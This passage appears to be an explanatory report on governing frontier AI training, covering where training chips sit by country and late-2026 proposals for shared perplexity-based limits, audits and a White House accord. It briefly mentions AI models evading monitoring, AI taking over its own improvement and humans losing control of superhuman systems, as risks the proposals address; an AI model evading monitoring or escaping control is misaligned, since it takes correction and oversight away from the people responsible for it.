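| A100 (2020) | Australia, Canada, China, France, Germany, Hong Kong, India, Ireland, Israel, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Sweden, United Kingdom |
| V100 (2017) | Argentina, Brazil, Chile, Indonesia, Malaysia, Mexico, Peru, Saudi Arabia, South Africa, Switzerland, Taiwan, Thailand, Turkey |
| None of these | Bahrain, Belgium, Finland, Norway, Philippines, Poland, Qatar, Spain, United Arab Emirates |

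Lehdonvirta and colleagues call countries with chips suited to training the "Compute North" and those with chips more useful for inference the "Compute South". They call the rest, which is most of the world's countries, the "Compute Desert". China had more regions with GPUs than the United States, 27 against 22, but 18 of the American regions offered A100s, compared with only 9 of the Chinese ones.

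The census counted regions but didn't count the chips in each one. One region might have a few hundred GPUs and another tens of thousands, and none of the ten experts the researchers interviewed would or could give numbers. The census also left out Google's own chips and the clusters that companies keep for themselves.

The availability of AI chips has changed since then, and the A100 is no longer a frontier training chip. Indonesia offered nothing better than a V100 in 2023, but Chinese companies have since rented much newer chips there and elsewhere in Asia. Governments in the region could now stop a foreign company's frontier-scale training run, at least until the company moved it elsewhere. The US government can threaten to do much the same to runs hosted by operators that depend on new Nvidia chips.

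None of this gives a foreign government authority over a training run in Texas. Taiwan, which is in the Compute South on this map, may have the most influence there. An order from Taipei to TSMC would eventually cut off an American developer's supply of new chips, but it would not affect a run already in progress.

The Chinese government could probably stop a Chinese company from training at home more easily than the US government could stop an American one. It has jurisdiction over nearly all the compute that Chinese developers have in China, and its officials have already discouraged companies from buying particular Nvidia chips.

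### Limits that developers set themselves

In late November 2026 OpenAI proposed a way to restrain training without involving suppliers. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested industry-wide limits with perplexity as a shared measure, according to *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026). Each company would promise not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough.

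Perplexity is another way to express pretraining loss:

perplexity = e^loss.

A loss of 2.08 gives a perplexity of about 8, which means the model's average uncertainty about the next token equals that of a choice among eight equally likely tokens. Better models have lower perplexity, so the limit would be a minimum perplexity.

On 30 November, OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, made a broader proposal. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they want laboratories to agree to limit how far AI surpasses human intelligence and to have safeguards ready before each step up. According to *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026), the limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people became more capable. Altman and Brockman argue that people might be unable to control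 even a perfectly aligned system if it were far beyond their understanding.

In his reply of 4 December, Kaplan welcomed the idea of shared measures but criticised pretraining loss as a limit. Such a limit would miss the gains from reinforcement learning, push companies towards more of it and be easy to cheat, as 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports. A developer could change its training, at almost no cost, so that the loss looked worse while the model stayed as good. Anthropic, which uses thousands of reinforcement learning environments, also has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents.

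Kaplan would therefore also track a model's overall ability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research.

An estimate of what a perplexity limit would achieve comes from Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*. Vladimir Ivanov compared open-weight models whose base models had the same perplexity, and found that they improved 52 per cent as fast as the best open-weight models overall (the plausible range is 35 to 75 per cent). At that rate, progress that now takes two years would take:

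2 ÷ 0.52 ≈ 3.8 years.

This is a best case for the limit, because companies that could no longer improve pretraining would move people and chips to other methods. Ivanov is also unsure whether the result holds for closed models.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive proposes backing voluntary promises with laws that require risk assessments, audits and evaluators who work inside the company (Amodei, 2026). The laws would also set speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. Amodei rejects a complete pause as neither feasible nor desirable. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that the essay also disclosed a delay in training, so a developer can evidently slow itself down when it chooses to.

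Developers may not keep cooperating voluntarily. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, a response to an earlier essay by Amodei, Karpf (2026) objects that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to go public. In a companion newsletter, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf rejects Amodei's comparison of independent evaluators to bank regulators, arguing that banks obey their regulators only because they fear serious government penalties.

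The White House Accord on Super Intelligence has no such penalties. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the one-page agreement on 29 September 2026. It calls for outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards, and President Trump called it "morally binding" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Hashim and colleagues report that the White House has since given developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors.

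Competition law could be another obstacle. Ball warns that rival laboratories risk an antitrust investigation just by sharing information. An agreement to hold back their products looks more like a cartel than sharing information does. Pachocki's version may be legally safer because each company would adopt the limits individually, but that also means any of them could drop out.

Hardware suppliers could do little to police these limits. A cloud provider can estimate how much compute a customer has used, but it can't work out a model's loss from a bill or a power meter. Someone would have to test the model on text that its developer had not chosen. That requires the developer's consent or a law that compels the developer to allow the test.
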